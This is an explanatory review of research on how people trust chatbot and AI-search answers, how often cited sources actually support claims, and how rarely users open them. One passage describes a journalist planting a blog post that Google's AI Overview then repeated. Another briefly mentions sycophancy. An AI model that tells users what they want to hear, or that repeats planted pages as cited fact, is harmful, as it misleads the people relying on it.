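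Charts can also mislead people, even when they contain no false sentences. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training or practical experience in data visualisation to make charts with ChatGPT. Across 60 sessions, participants used data on films or cars for tasks such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. They had no time limit and wrote down what they had learned from the charts.

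Participants rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Yet 26 of the 60 sessions contained a chart that was unusable or hard to use, a factually wrong conclusion in the participant's notes, or both. Participants copied none of the 11 wrong conclusions from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts with design problems, which suggests that participants misread charts they thought were clear. Several cited clarity and ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions as reasons for their trust, but neither shows that the program calculated the right thing. For example, two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other.

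Eight of the 20 participants voiced scepticism about ChatGPT's output, but participants tried to verify data only three times in all 60 sessions. The eight sceptics made two of those attempts, and the other twelve participants made one. One of the people with the contradictory film charts had said that they didn't really trust ChatGPT with complicated graphs, but did not try to verify any data.

Lee and colleagues had no comparison group using another interface, so their study can't show that chat caused the lack of checking. They also sent the 60 opening requests to Gemini and Claude. Neither produced an unusable chart, while ChatGPT had produced four from the same requests. Better charts would reduce the harm from not checking, but no novices took part in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would check those systems' output more often.

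### Why people doubt chatbots but accept their answers

The findings of doubt and belief could seem contradictory only because the studies sampled different people. Most of those who doubted chat in the factory study had a background in computer science, while Anderl and colleagues recruited from a general pool of online participants. But the contradiction also appears within Anderl and colleagues' sample. Participants found individual answers more credible when they came from a conversational agent, but when asked about each kind of source in general, they rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy.

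A better explanation is that the two questions draw on different information. Asked about chatbots in general, people can think of what they have read about hallucinations, or of the unexplained and changing answers they complain about. Asked about a particular answer, they have the answer in front of them and can judge whether it sounds right. In their second experiment, Anderl and colleagues removed the names and logos of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia for half the participants, and this made no measurable difference to the ratings. If people had been judging answers by the reputation of the product, removing its name should have changed something. (A label that marks text as AI-generated is a different cue and may have effects of its own.)

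Differences in people's general attitudes still matter. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with wrong answers and less likely to consult other sources. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, whether or not the chatbot was right. Participants completed the trust questionnaire after the task, so the task may have influenced their scores. The result is compatible with the gap between general attitudes and ratings of single answers, because someone can trust chatbots more than other people do and still rate encyclopedias above chatbots.

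Passive reading doesn't explain the contradiction by itself. If people believed false answers only because they were reading someone else's conversation, their doubts should return once they asked their own questions. Mayerhofer and colleagues' participants and the chart novices did voice doubts, but mostly went ahead anyway. Anderl and colleagues expect real interaction to strengthen the effect of conversation, since it should increase social presence. Testing this would require giving the same false answers, in both chat and a static format, to people who ask the questions and people who only watch.

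Using a chatbot for a task adds the effort of checking its answers. A participant who rates a screenshot can express doubt by choosing a lower number, but someone with a task to finish has to open another page, read it and perhaps start again. Several of Mayerhofer and colleagues' participants said, as they accepted an answer, that they were accepting less reliability for convenience. People who know that chatbots sometimes make things up still can't tell from that alone whether the sentence about traction is invented, and if it sounds as plausible as the rest, they have no particular reason to check it.

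## Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

A link beside a chatbot's sentence lets readers check it, but may also lead them to believe it without checking. To separate these effects, researchers have kept the answers the same and changed only the citations. A citation can be wrong even when the answer is right, so these experiments mostly test whether people respond to the presence of a link or to the content of the linked source. They provide less evidence about whether links make people accept false answers.

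### Relevant and random links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT wrote the replies, and the study's website cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, displayed as bracketed numbers. The website searched Google for the finished reply and attached the top results as citations. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it instead attached links from other participants' questions, so a reply about the distance to the moon could cite a page about taxes.

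Participants rated their trust in replies on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 for replies without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Trust was clearly higher with either one or five citations than with none (p = .001 or lower), but did not differ clearly between one and five.

The model finished writing the answer before the search began, so none of these links could have been a source for it. Wallat and colleagues would call even the relevant citations unfaithful.

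Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their numbers support this only weakly. After adjustment for age, education and other traits, relevant citations raised ratings by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones, only 0.13 above no citations. They report no direct test of this last difference. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings suggest a standard error of at least 0.11, so the difference could easily be chance. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. These averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the uncited answers (p = .38).

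The gap between relevant and random links is hard to explain. The two kinds looked identical until participants moved the mouse over a link's number to see its web address, which they did for only one cited answer in ten. For these checked answers alone to produce an average gap of 0.27, those with relevant links would have needed ratings close to the top of the scale, but checked answers tended to get lower ratings than unchecked ones. Participants' ratings also did not fall measurably on later questions after they had seen a random link.

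A more likely explanation is that people in one group happened to rate more generously. The analysis treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are. The overall effect of citations is larger relative to its error, so it is more likely to be real, though the same problem applies.

### Trust as the absence of monitoring

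Ding and colleagues take their theory from the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and goes home. On this view, a citation raises trust by making monitoring possible, but a person who checks the citation shows a lack of trust. Ding and colleagues also draw on social proof, the tendency to follow what others seem to endorse. A link can look like an endorsement by whoever runs the website.

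As the theory predicts, people gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Participants decided whether to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, although the paper's abstract could suggest it did by describing a decrease in trust when participants checked. Sceptical people may check more often and also rate everything lower, or an odd-looking answer may prompt both a check and a low rating. Disappointing links could also have lowered trust, but the steady ratings after random links are evidence against a large effect of that kind. The statistical model used trust to predict checking, so its results can't separate these explanations. To find out what checking does, researchers would have to choose at random who opens the links.

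The website's data are also weak evidence that people checked the citations. It recorded when they moved the mouse over a number, which revealed an address but not the page itself, and some people may have done this by accident. Among people shown five citations, 58% did so at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. The people shown five may have been more curious, or they may have been more likely to move the mouse over a number by chance because there were more of them.

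Participants' lack of checking is weak evidence of trust. They earned two dollars for a task that took about 17 minutes and faced no consequences if an answer was wrong, so they had little reason to check even if they had doubts.

### The same text with and without references

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults. Each participant read answers to the same nine search queries. Five concerned policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four were ordinary searches, such as how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, and everyone read the same wording.

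Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five ratings. They call the result trust, though it is closer to perceived credibility. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

The six groups saw different presentations. The last two columns of the table show how much each group's average differed from that of people who saw a plain AI answer.

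| Presentation | People | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answer, labelled as AI-generated | 814 | – | – |
| Same text as a traditional search result, labelled as not AI-generated | 842 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with clickable references | 785 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with coloured highlights for certainty | 817 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | 857 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
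| AI answer after an explanation of how AI search works | 812 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

References raised trust by 0.09 points. Highlighting had a larger effect in the other direction. Green highlights marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange highlights marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlights than for answers with both colours.

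The near-zero average for user feedback combines two opposite versions. Answers that 5% to 35% of users had supposedly found helpful scored 0.21 lower than answers that 65% to 95% had supposedly found helpful. The explanation of AI search's strengths and weaknesses made no difference on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

Li and Aral also report that references raised trust whether or not they were valid. To test this, they made a second version of seven answers, replacing one reference in each with a bad one. Five of the new links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the reference group saw the bad version of three answers. Trust was 0.02 points lower for those answers, which was not a significant difference.

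The test was mild because the other references were unchanged and a broken link looks normal until someone clicks it. The margin of error also allows for a loss of about 0.05 points, roughly half the gain from references. For irrelevant links alone, the margin is too wide to conclude much. The result therefore shows that readers rarely react to one bad link among others, but not that they would trust an answer whose references were all invented. Ding and colleagues' experiment with random links comes closer to that case, and it found only weak evidence of a benefit.

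People paid slightly more attention to answers with references. They spent six seconds longer on each page and made about one extra click for every three answers, though the count includes clicks anywhere on the page. Attention was highest on the first answer, but even people whose first answer contained a bad reference did not trust it measurably less.

Two of the nine answers contained errors that Google's system had made itself. The answer about fighting inflation listed higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. The vaccine answer limited a booster recommendation to people aged 19 to 26, although the article it cited gave a much wider age range. References clearly raised trust in the inflation answer but not in the vaccine answer. The inflation result is the closest the experiment comes to showing that citations make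 a wrong answer more believable, but it comes from a single answer that was only partly wrong.

Li and Aral checked their results by randomly reassigning people to the groups 500 times and counting how often a difference as large as the real one appeared. For references, this happened in 3% of the reassignments, so the effect remained statistically significant, though the evidence was weaker than the original test suggested (p < .001). For the lower trust in AI-labelled answers, it happened in 27%, so that difference may well be due to chance. The original test had treated 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. People's lower willingness to share AI-labelled answers remained significant in the check (p = .024).

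Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) repeat the finding that even incorrect or hallucinated references raise trust in a follow-up paper, *The Rise of AI Search*. They report no new experiment on this point and don't mention how little of the referencing in each answer was bad.

### Which questions and which readers

References clearly raised trust on only three of Li and Aral's nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. In a direct test, the effect on trust varied between topics (p = .03 after correction for multiple tests). This test was needed because each topic has less data than the whole study, so an effect that is equal on all topics could still be significant on only some of them. The same test showed no clear variation in the effect on willingness to share.

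The effect was also larger for people without a college degree, people who worked outside technology, and Democrats. Aral and colleagues conclude that less educated and less tech-savvy people are more vulnerable to errors in AI search. But the same groups started out warier of AI answers. References may therefore have brought their trust closer to everyone else's, which would count as vulnerability only if everyone else trusted the answers too much.

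A small study suggests that sources matter more for factual questions than for matters of opinion. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers and choose which they trusted more, first without and then with an explanation. Depending on the question, the explanation listed supporting passages, linked individual statements to passages, or pointed out missing aspects of the topic. The explanations were always truthful, so an answer that a model had generated without retrieving sources came with a notice that it had no traceable origin.

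In their comments, participants often said that sources were the deciding factor on factual questions. They tended to ignore sources on subjective questions, and one wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions." This evidence is weak, because the study did not compare the same kind of explanation across factual and subjective questions, and six workers supplied 60% of the comparisons.

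Explanations also raised the number of times people chose the higher-quality answer, from 84 to 165 of 300. Whether this shows better discrimination depends on what "higher-quality" means. For two of the three kinds of explanation, the answer written without documents was treated as the weaker one even if everything in it was true, so people who moved towards the sourced answer counted as improving by definition. The result does show that readers respond to an honest notice that an answer has no sources, which a row of links alone does not provide.

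Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences more often than not when they were paired with any other category, including in 76% of comparisons with vague statements. They also chose 62% of the sentences that contained numbers. If people trusted citations most where they wanted them most, the effect of citations on trust should be large for medical claims.

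Yet references had no clear effect on trust in the vaccine answer in Li and Aral's study. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested labels for sources and for the model's confidence on 5,151 people, and found that people were sceptical of medical answers whichever label the answers carried. Someone who wants a source for a medical claim may want to read it, not just see a link.

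### Preferring an answer is different from trusting it

The largest body of evidence on citations comes from users' votes between pairs of AI answers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where users typed a request, received answers from two anonymous models with web search, and chose the one they preferred. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks from people in many countries.

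To see which features were associated with winning, Miroyan and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts results from the difference in strength. If two AI models have strengths a and b, the chance that the first wins is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), ignoring ties. They added a term for the difference in the number of citations, and its coefficient was 0.209. Between two equally strong AI models, an advantage of one unit on the normalised citation scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

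For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model read each cited page and judge whether it supported the claim beside it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These are correlations, as the paper points out. An answer with more cited claims may also be more thorough, and users may have voted for the thoroughness. Votes also don't measure trust. Users voted for longer answers too, and someone may prefer the more useful of two answers while doubting both.

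Votes on answers that cited Wikipedia show how much preference and trust can differ. These answers tended to lose, while those that cited community blogs or social media tended to win. But people in Anderl and colleagues' experiments rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy kind of source. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old to cover recent news, neither of which implies that users thought the articles were false.

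Asking people directly about trust avoids this problem but leaves another. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications*, describe a tool that suggests answers for application forms and cites the student's documents. In a pilot with five students and five counsellors, they report that 89% of evaluators said the citations increased their trust. No share of ten people equals 89%, so the figure must count individual ratings or leave somebody out. The question was about confidence that an answer was accurate and grounded in "your actual experiences", but the applications belonged to simulated students.

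A larger pilot with a better question would still not show whether the extra trust was deserved. Suppose citations helped evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones, so that they trusted the right ones more and the wrong ones less. If most answers were right, nearly all evaluators could truthfully say that citations had increased their trust. They would say the same if citations had increased overreliance by making them trust every answer more, including the wrong ones.

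To distinguish the two, the researchers could plant errors, such as a suggested answer that misstates a test score but links to the real score report, and compare what people accept with and without citations. Even a real change in trust may not change how much people rely on the system. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in a scholarly answer to its evidence. Participants trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations but relied on it just as much.

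### Is it reasonable to trust an answer because it has citations?

Most readers can't directly judge an answer about an unfamiliar subject, so they rely on signs of quality that are easier to see, such as a citation or the name of the cited website. Technion's *Who says that’s true?*, a summary of research on how people question a chatbot, reports that participants often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information.

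Warren and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that people rely on citations when they don't know whether an answer is correct. Source and confidence labels slightly changed how participants saw an answer, but the differences disappeared once participants learned whether it was correct. Outside an experiment, people rarely get that information.

A reader who trusts cited answers more without opening a link is using good evidence if those answers are right more often than uncited ones. How much more to trust them depends on how much more often citations accompany right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of the answers a pharmacist reads are right, and that citations accompany 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 63 are right and cited and 18 are wrong and cited, so a cited answer has a 78% chance of being right. She should trust it a little more than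 the average answer. Ding and colleagues, and Li and Aral, also measured small increases in trust.

Some evidence suggests that web search improves answers to certain questions. Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model with and without web search in a general chat contest and hid the citations, so links could not influence the votes. Users preferred the version with search on factual questions (p = .012), but neither version had a clear advantage across all questions. Although votes do not measure accuracy, this result suggests that users who favour cited answers on factual questions are responding partly to better content.

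The argument is weaker when every answer has citations. Aral and colleagues found references in 92% of Google's AI answers on subjects other than Covid. If the pharmacist's tool cites sources for 92% of its right answers and 92% of its wrong ones, a cited answer still has a 70% chance of being right, so the citation doesn't help her judge it. Cited sources also don't always support the claims. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that one claim in nine lacked support from the cited source.

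More links do not reliably indicate a better answer either. The most successful models in Search Arena were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. They cited fewer sources than comparable non-reasoning models, apparently because they discarded irrelevant pages. Ding and colleagues' participants trusted answers with one citation about as much as those with five, which seems sensible, but Search Arena voters favoured answers with more citations.

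Companies can also add citations without improving the answer. Ding and colleagues' website added them through a single search after the model had finished answering, and ratings rose. Readers who had learned to trust cited answers when the citations came from careful research would keep trusting them if a company switched to this method, because the screen would look the same.

The pharmacist can therefore reasonably prefer a tool that searches medical papers to one that answers from memory. But if the tool shows similar links beside its answers on common and rare drugs, the links give her no reason to trust both answers equally. She would have to open them to find out which answer is better supported.

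## How often do cited sources support the answer?

Researchers test whether citations deserve people's trust by comparing the answer with the linked pages. Three audits of Google's AI Overviews found that about 11%, 33% and 43% of claims were unsupported in 2026. Much of the difference comes from how the auditors counted.

### How a system produces a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first turns the user's question into search terms. If the pharmacist asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65, but the system searches only for the drug and "blood pressure", it may miss the trials in older people. She won't notice unless the interface shows the search terms.

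The system then retrieves the pages or passages that match best, by comparing either words or lists of numbers that represent meaning. A page can match perfectly and still be false, so an answer can be wrong even when it reports its source correctly. This happened with Google's AI Overview after the journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he came first. A day later, the overview ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article.

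A model can take in only so much text at once, so the system selects which pages or extracts to pass to it. A short extract may omit the year or patient group a figure applies to. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe an overview that stated the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time, but for the 2025 ceremony.

When the model writes the answer, it can misread a good source or add something from its training. In an example from the Miami Herald article, the question was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as a member.

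The last step is attaching the citations. A model that writes the web addresses itself can invent one. If software picks the links from pages it has retrieved, the pages exist but may not contain the claim, especially when the links are added after the answer is written, as they were on Ding and colleagues' website. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

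### Citation recall and precision

Auditors measure how well citations support an answer using citation recall (the share of claims fully supported by their citations) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their claim). Liu, Zhang and Liang introduced both measures in 2023. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), they found that generative systems often cited sources that did not support the claims.

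Suppose the pharmacist's summary makes ten claims and has twelve citations. Seven claims have nine supporting citations between them. An eighth has three citations, none of which supports it, and the last two have no citations. Recall is 7/10, or 0.70, and precision is 9/12, or 0.75.

Precision and recall can change independently. If the company deleted the three bad links, precision would rise to 1 while recall stayed at 0.70, and the pharmacist would still have three claims she couldn't check. Recall also depends on how the auditor treats claims that have no citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a method for training AI research assistants, scores such claims as zero if they state a fact that needs a source. An auditor who left them out would report a recall of 7/8, or about 0.88, for the same summary.

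As with grounding, a source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the overview's three sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so someone checking the citation could have found support for the wrong date. Another was a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no date. If the overview had given 1986 and cited only that post, its answer would have been true but unsupported.

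### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

All three audits used an AI model to compare claims with sources, because there were far too many to read by hand.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Hard factual questions | Trending Google searches | Health questions |
| Unit | Single claims | Single facts (98,020) | Statements with a citation (12,175) |
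| Evidence | The passages that the links point to | Full text of every page the overview cites | Pages cited for the statement |
| Supported | 67% | 89% | 47%, or 57% after correction |

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, the same one in nine that Petrova reported. Of all claims, 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with one another. Their system could not read social media or video pages. The 11% would fall to about 5% if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them. Some weather forecasts also counted as errors because the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it.

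Other choices made the result more favourable to Google. The Oscars claim counted as supported, under a category for vague support, although the time came from the previous year's ceremony. Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and found only two mistakes. In both, the system had overrated the support for the claim.

Agnoli and colleagues took their 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations from OpenAI for which doctors have listed what a good answer should and should not contain. Their checking model judged that the sources supported 47% of the cited statements. The model was stricter than human coders. In a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 54% and they accepted 67%. After correcting for the model's errors, the researchers estimated that 57% of cited statements were supported, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Another 4,996 factual statements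 had no citation. Counting those as failures, as *DEEPRUBRIC* does, would lower the corrected figure to about 40%.

The difficulty of the health questions explains little of the gap. Support fell only from 52% on the least complex questions to 46% on the most complex, and the short questions gave similar results to the full set. Xu and colleagues found 95% support on health topics, their highest rate for any subject, though from only 74 overviews.

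The definitions probably matter more. Xu and colleagues counted a fact as supported if it appeared in any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages cited for that statement. Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single facts. If a sentence contains two facts and each has an 89% chance of support, both are supported only 79% of the time (assuming the two are independent), so whole sentences fail more often. Both results can be true if most facts in an overview appear in at least one of its cited pages, but often not in the page linked nearest to them. A pharmacist who didn't find a fact on that page would have to check the others, and an overview cites about eight pages on average.

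Failure rates are higher when counted per answer than per claim, because an answer can contain many claims and any of them can fail. In Xu and colleagues' audit, only 11% of claims failed, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one failed claim.

### When accuracy and support come apart

Oumi, a start-up that builds tools for checking AI output, analyzed Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It put more than 4,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked websites did not completely support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about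 40%.

Oumi judged an overview correct if it answered the question, but fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it, including extra details. Many correct answers counted as unsupported may therefore have had a good source for the answer itself. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. These problems apply to both rounds, so they don't easily explain why support fell as accuracy rose.

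Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade each overview against the doctors' lists to test whether overviews with better-supported statements were more accurate and complete. Better-supported overviews did not score measurably higher (a correlation of .01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Overviews without citations scored 40%, and those with citations scored 39%. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training, in which case the links have little to do with the content.

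Omissions partly explain this result. They accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, while incorrect statements accounted for only 11%. Checking citations can't detect an omission, so even perfect citations wouldn't have recovered most of the lost points. The finding shows that readers can't pick out the better health answers by looking for links, but researchers would have to grade the statements one by one to learn whether unsupported ones are as likely to be true as supported ones.

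For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. Google cited no sources in 18% of overviews on high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6% on low-risk ones. This difference was smaller among short questions, which are closer to what most people type into a search engine.

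### News and chat assistants

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of answers, such as a source that didn't support the text, a misleading attribution or no source. They found significant inaccuracies in 20%.

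Gemini accounts for much of the first figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one case, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as news and linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, and it gave the assistants another way to fail. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of answers it rated as having any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

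CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports an even higher error rate. In a February 2025 test, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages.

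The test measured whether a tool could identify a given article, not whether its sources supported an answer to an ordinary question. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, so declining to answer would have been reasonable in those cases. But every tool except Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. Invented addresses are easier to catch than the other failures because the link doesn't open, while readers have to read some of a working page to tell that it's the wrong one.

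All of these systems have since had several new versions, so the 2025 rates are poor estimates of how often today's assistants fail. However, the 2026 audits of Google show that unsupported claims still occur.

### The quality of the sources

Some audits examine which sources a system cites without checking whether those sources support the text. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) rated 1,517 references that nine chat systems gave in answer to 30 questions in July 2025. It scored each reference out of 20 for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.5, and the lowest-scoring system, Hunyuan-TurboS, averaged 11.7.

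References from the Chinese model Qwen scored second highest of the nine for authority but lowest for both relevance and accuracy. The scoring method may be partly responsible. The researchers gave nonexistent pages the lowest marks for accuracy and relevance but judged their authority from the details in the reference, so an invented article on a respected website could still score well for authority. Readers who judge a source by the name of its website would also overrate such an article.

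Whether AI Overviews cite better sources than ordinary search results seems to depend on how many results they are compared with. Xu and colleagues found the cited websites more credible on average than the ordinary results on the first page. That advantage disappeared when they compared the cited websites with only the top five results, and the top three were slightly more credible than the cited websites. Agnoli and colleagues, who also used only the top five, found the cited websites slightly worse on four of six criteria for health websites. People who used to read only the first few results have therefore gained nothing in source quality and may have lost a little.

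*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on how unevenly systems provide sources. In June and July 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google 20 mental-health questions in English and three of those questions in six other languages. They collected 15,942 citations from 1,140 answers. Government sites, commercial health sites and academic sources each made up about 22% of the English citations, but the commercial share rose to 34% for questions about medication.

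Across all languages, 7% of answers had no citations, but the rate was much higher for some products in some languages. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and in 23% of its answers in Japanese. Google cited nothing in 30% of its answers in Hindi. An answer without citations has zero citation recall, even if it is accurate. Adding "List your Sources." to the question had little effect on the number of citations from Google or Perplexity.

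Language models may have written a growing share of the sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get cited, describes an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if a model wrote the page from memory, the citation leads only to another model's unsupported claim.

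### How much retrieval improves accuracy

Search can improve a system's answers even when the system cites sources badly. Researchers measure this benefit by giving the same model the same questions with and without search.

Web search can greatly improve accuracy when the answer is on a page it can find. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping hazardous materials. On the part of the test that required looking up entries in the official list of dangerous goods, web search raised the accuracy of three small commercial models by an average of 25 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini improved from 32% to 82%, close to large models working without search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less than six points, and its costs rose more than 500-fold.

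*WildSEEK* (2026), by contrast, found that search did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Its questions included analytical ones as well as requests for single facts. Sometimes no single page answers an analytical question, and the model has to combine and weigh what it finds. Search did reduce some other faults, most clearly sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

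Search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Look It Up* (2025) compared models' answers with and without search on questions where the model had chosen to search. GPT-5-mini answered 244 of these correctly without search and got 26 of those (about 11%) wrong with it. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The paper describes errors caused by retrieval as relatively rare across the four models it tested. A more frequent problem was that many wrong answers stayed wrong after a search.

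Whether search helps therefore depends on how much the model already knows. Let *a* be its accuracy without search, *f* the share of its wrong answers that search corrects, and *b* the share of its right answers that search spoils. Then:

accuracy with search = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose that search corrects 60% of a model's wrong answers (*f*) and spoils 11% of its right ones (*b*). A model that is right 40% of the time without search improves to about 72%, but one that is right 90% of the time drops to about 86%. Search stops helping when the model's accuracy without it reaches *f*/(*f* + *b*), here about 85%. In practice, a stronger model is likely to do better than this because it can skip unnecessary searches and ignore bad pages. Even so, the formula shows why we can't infer much about a strong model's gain on familiar facts from a small model's large gain on obscure ones.

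The accuracy of AI Overviews can be compared only roughly with that of Gemini without search. The Miami Herald article reports that Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own test, while Oumi found errors in 9% of the overviews. The error rate would be about two thirds lower with search, but the two companies may have used different questions or different versions of the model. Google says that search makes the overviews more accurate than Gemini alone.

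Search also exposes a model to errors it could not have made from memory. Without search, Gemini could not have repeated a joke that Germain had published the day before, though it might have invented a champion hot-dog eater. Anyone who can get a page into the search results can try to influence the answer, and if they succeed, the cited page will fully support it.

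## Does checking sources help people catch wrong answers?

People who open a cited source catch more wrong answers than people who don't. But most people leave most sources unopened, and many who do open one still accept the wrong answer.

### How often people open cited sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) provides the best evidence from everyday browsing. It uses the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

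The 1% figure probably undercounts checking. Pew counted only clicks on the first three cited sources, and only when the source was the next page the person visited. Phones may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more". Some people may also have checked the summary against an ordinary search result. Even if every click on a result was a check, the total would be only about 9% of visits.

Longer searches and questions are more likely to produce an AI summary, and people might click less after such searches anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the wording of the search and each person's habits, and people still clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared. A field experiment with more than 1,000 users gives stronger evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks.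 In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen report that summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by about 40% without making people more satisfied with their searches.

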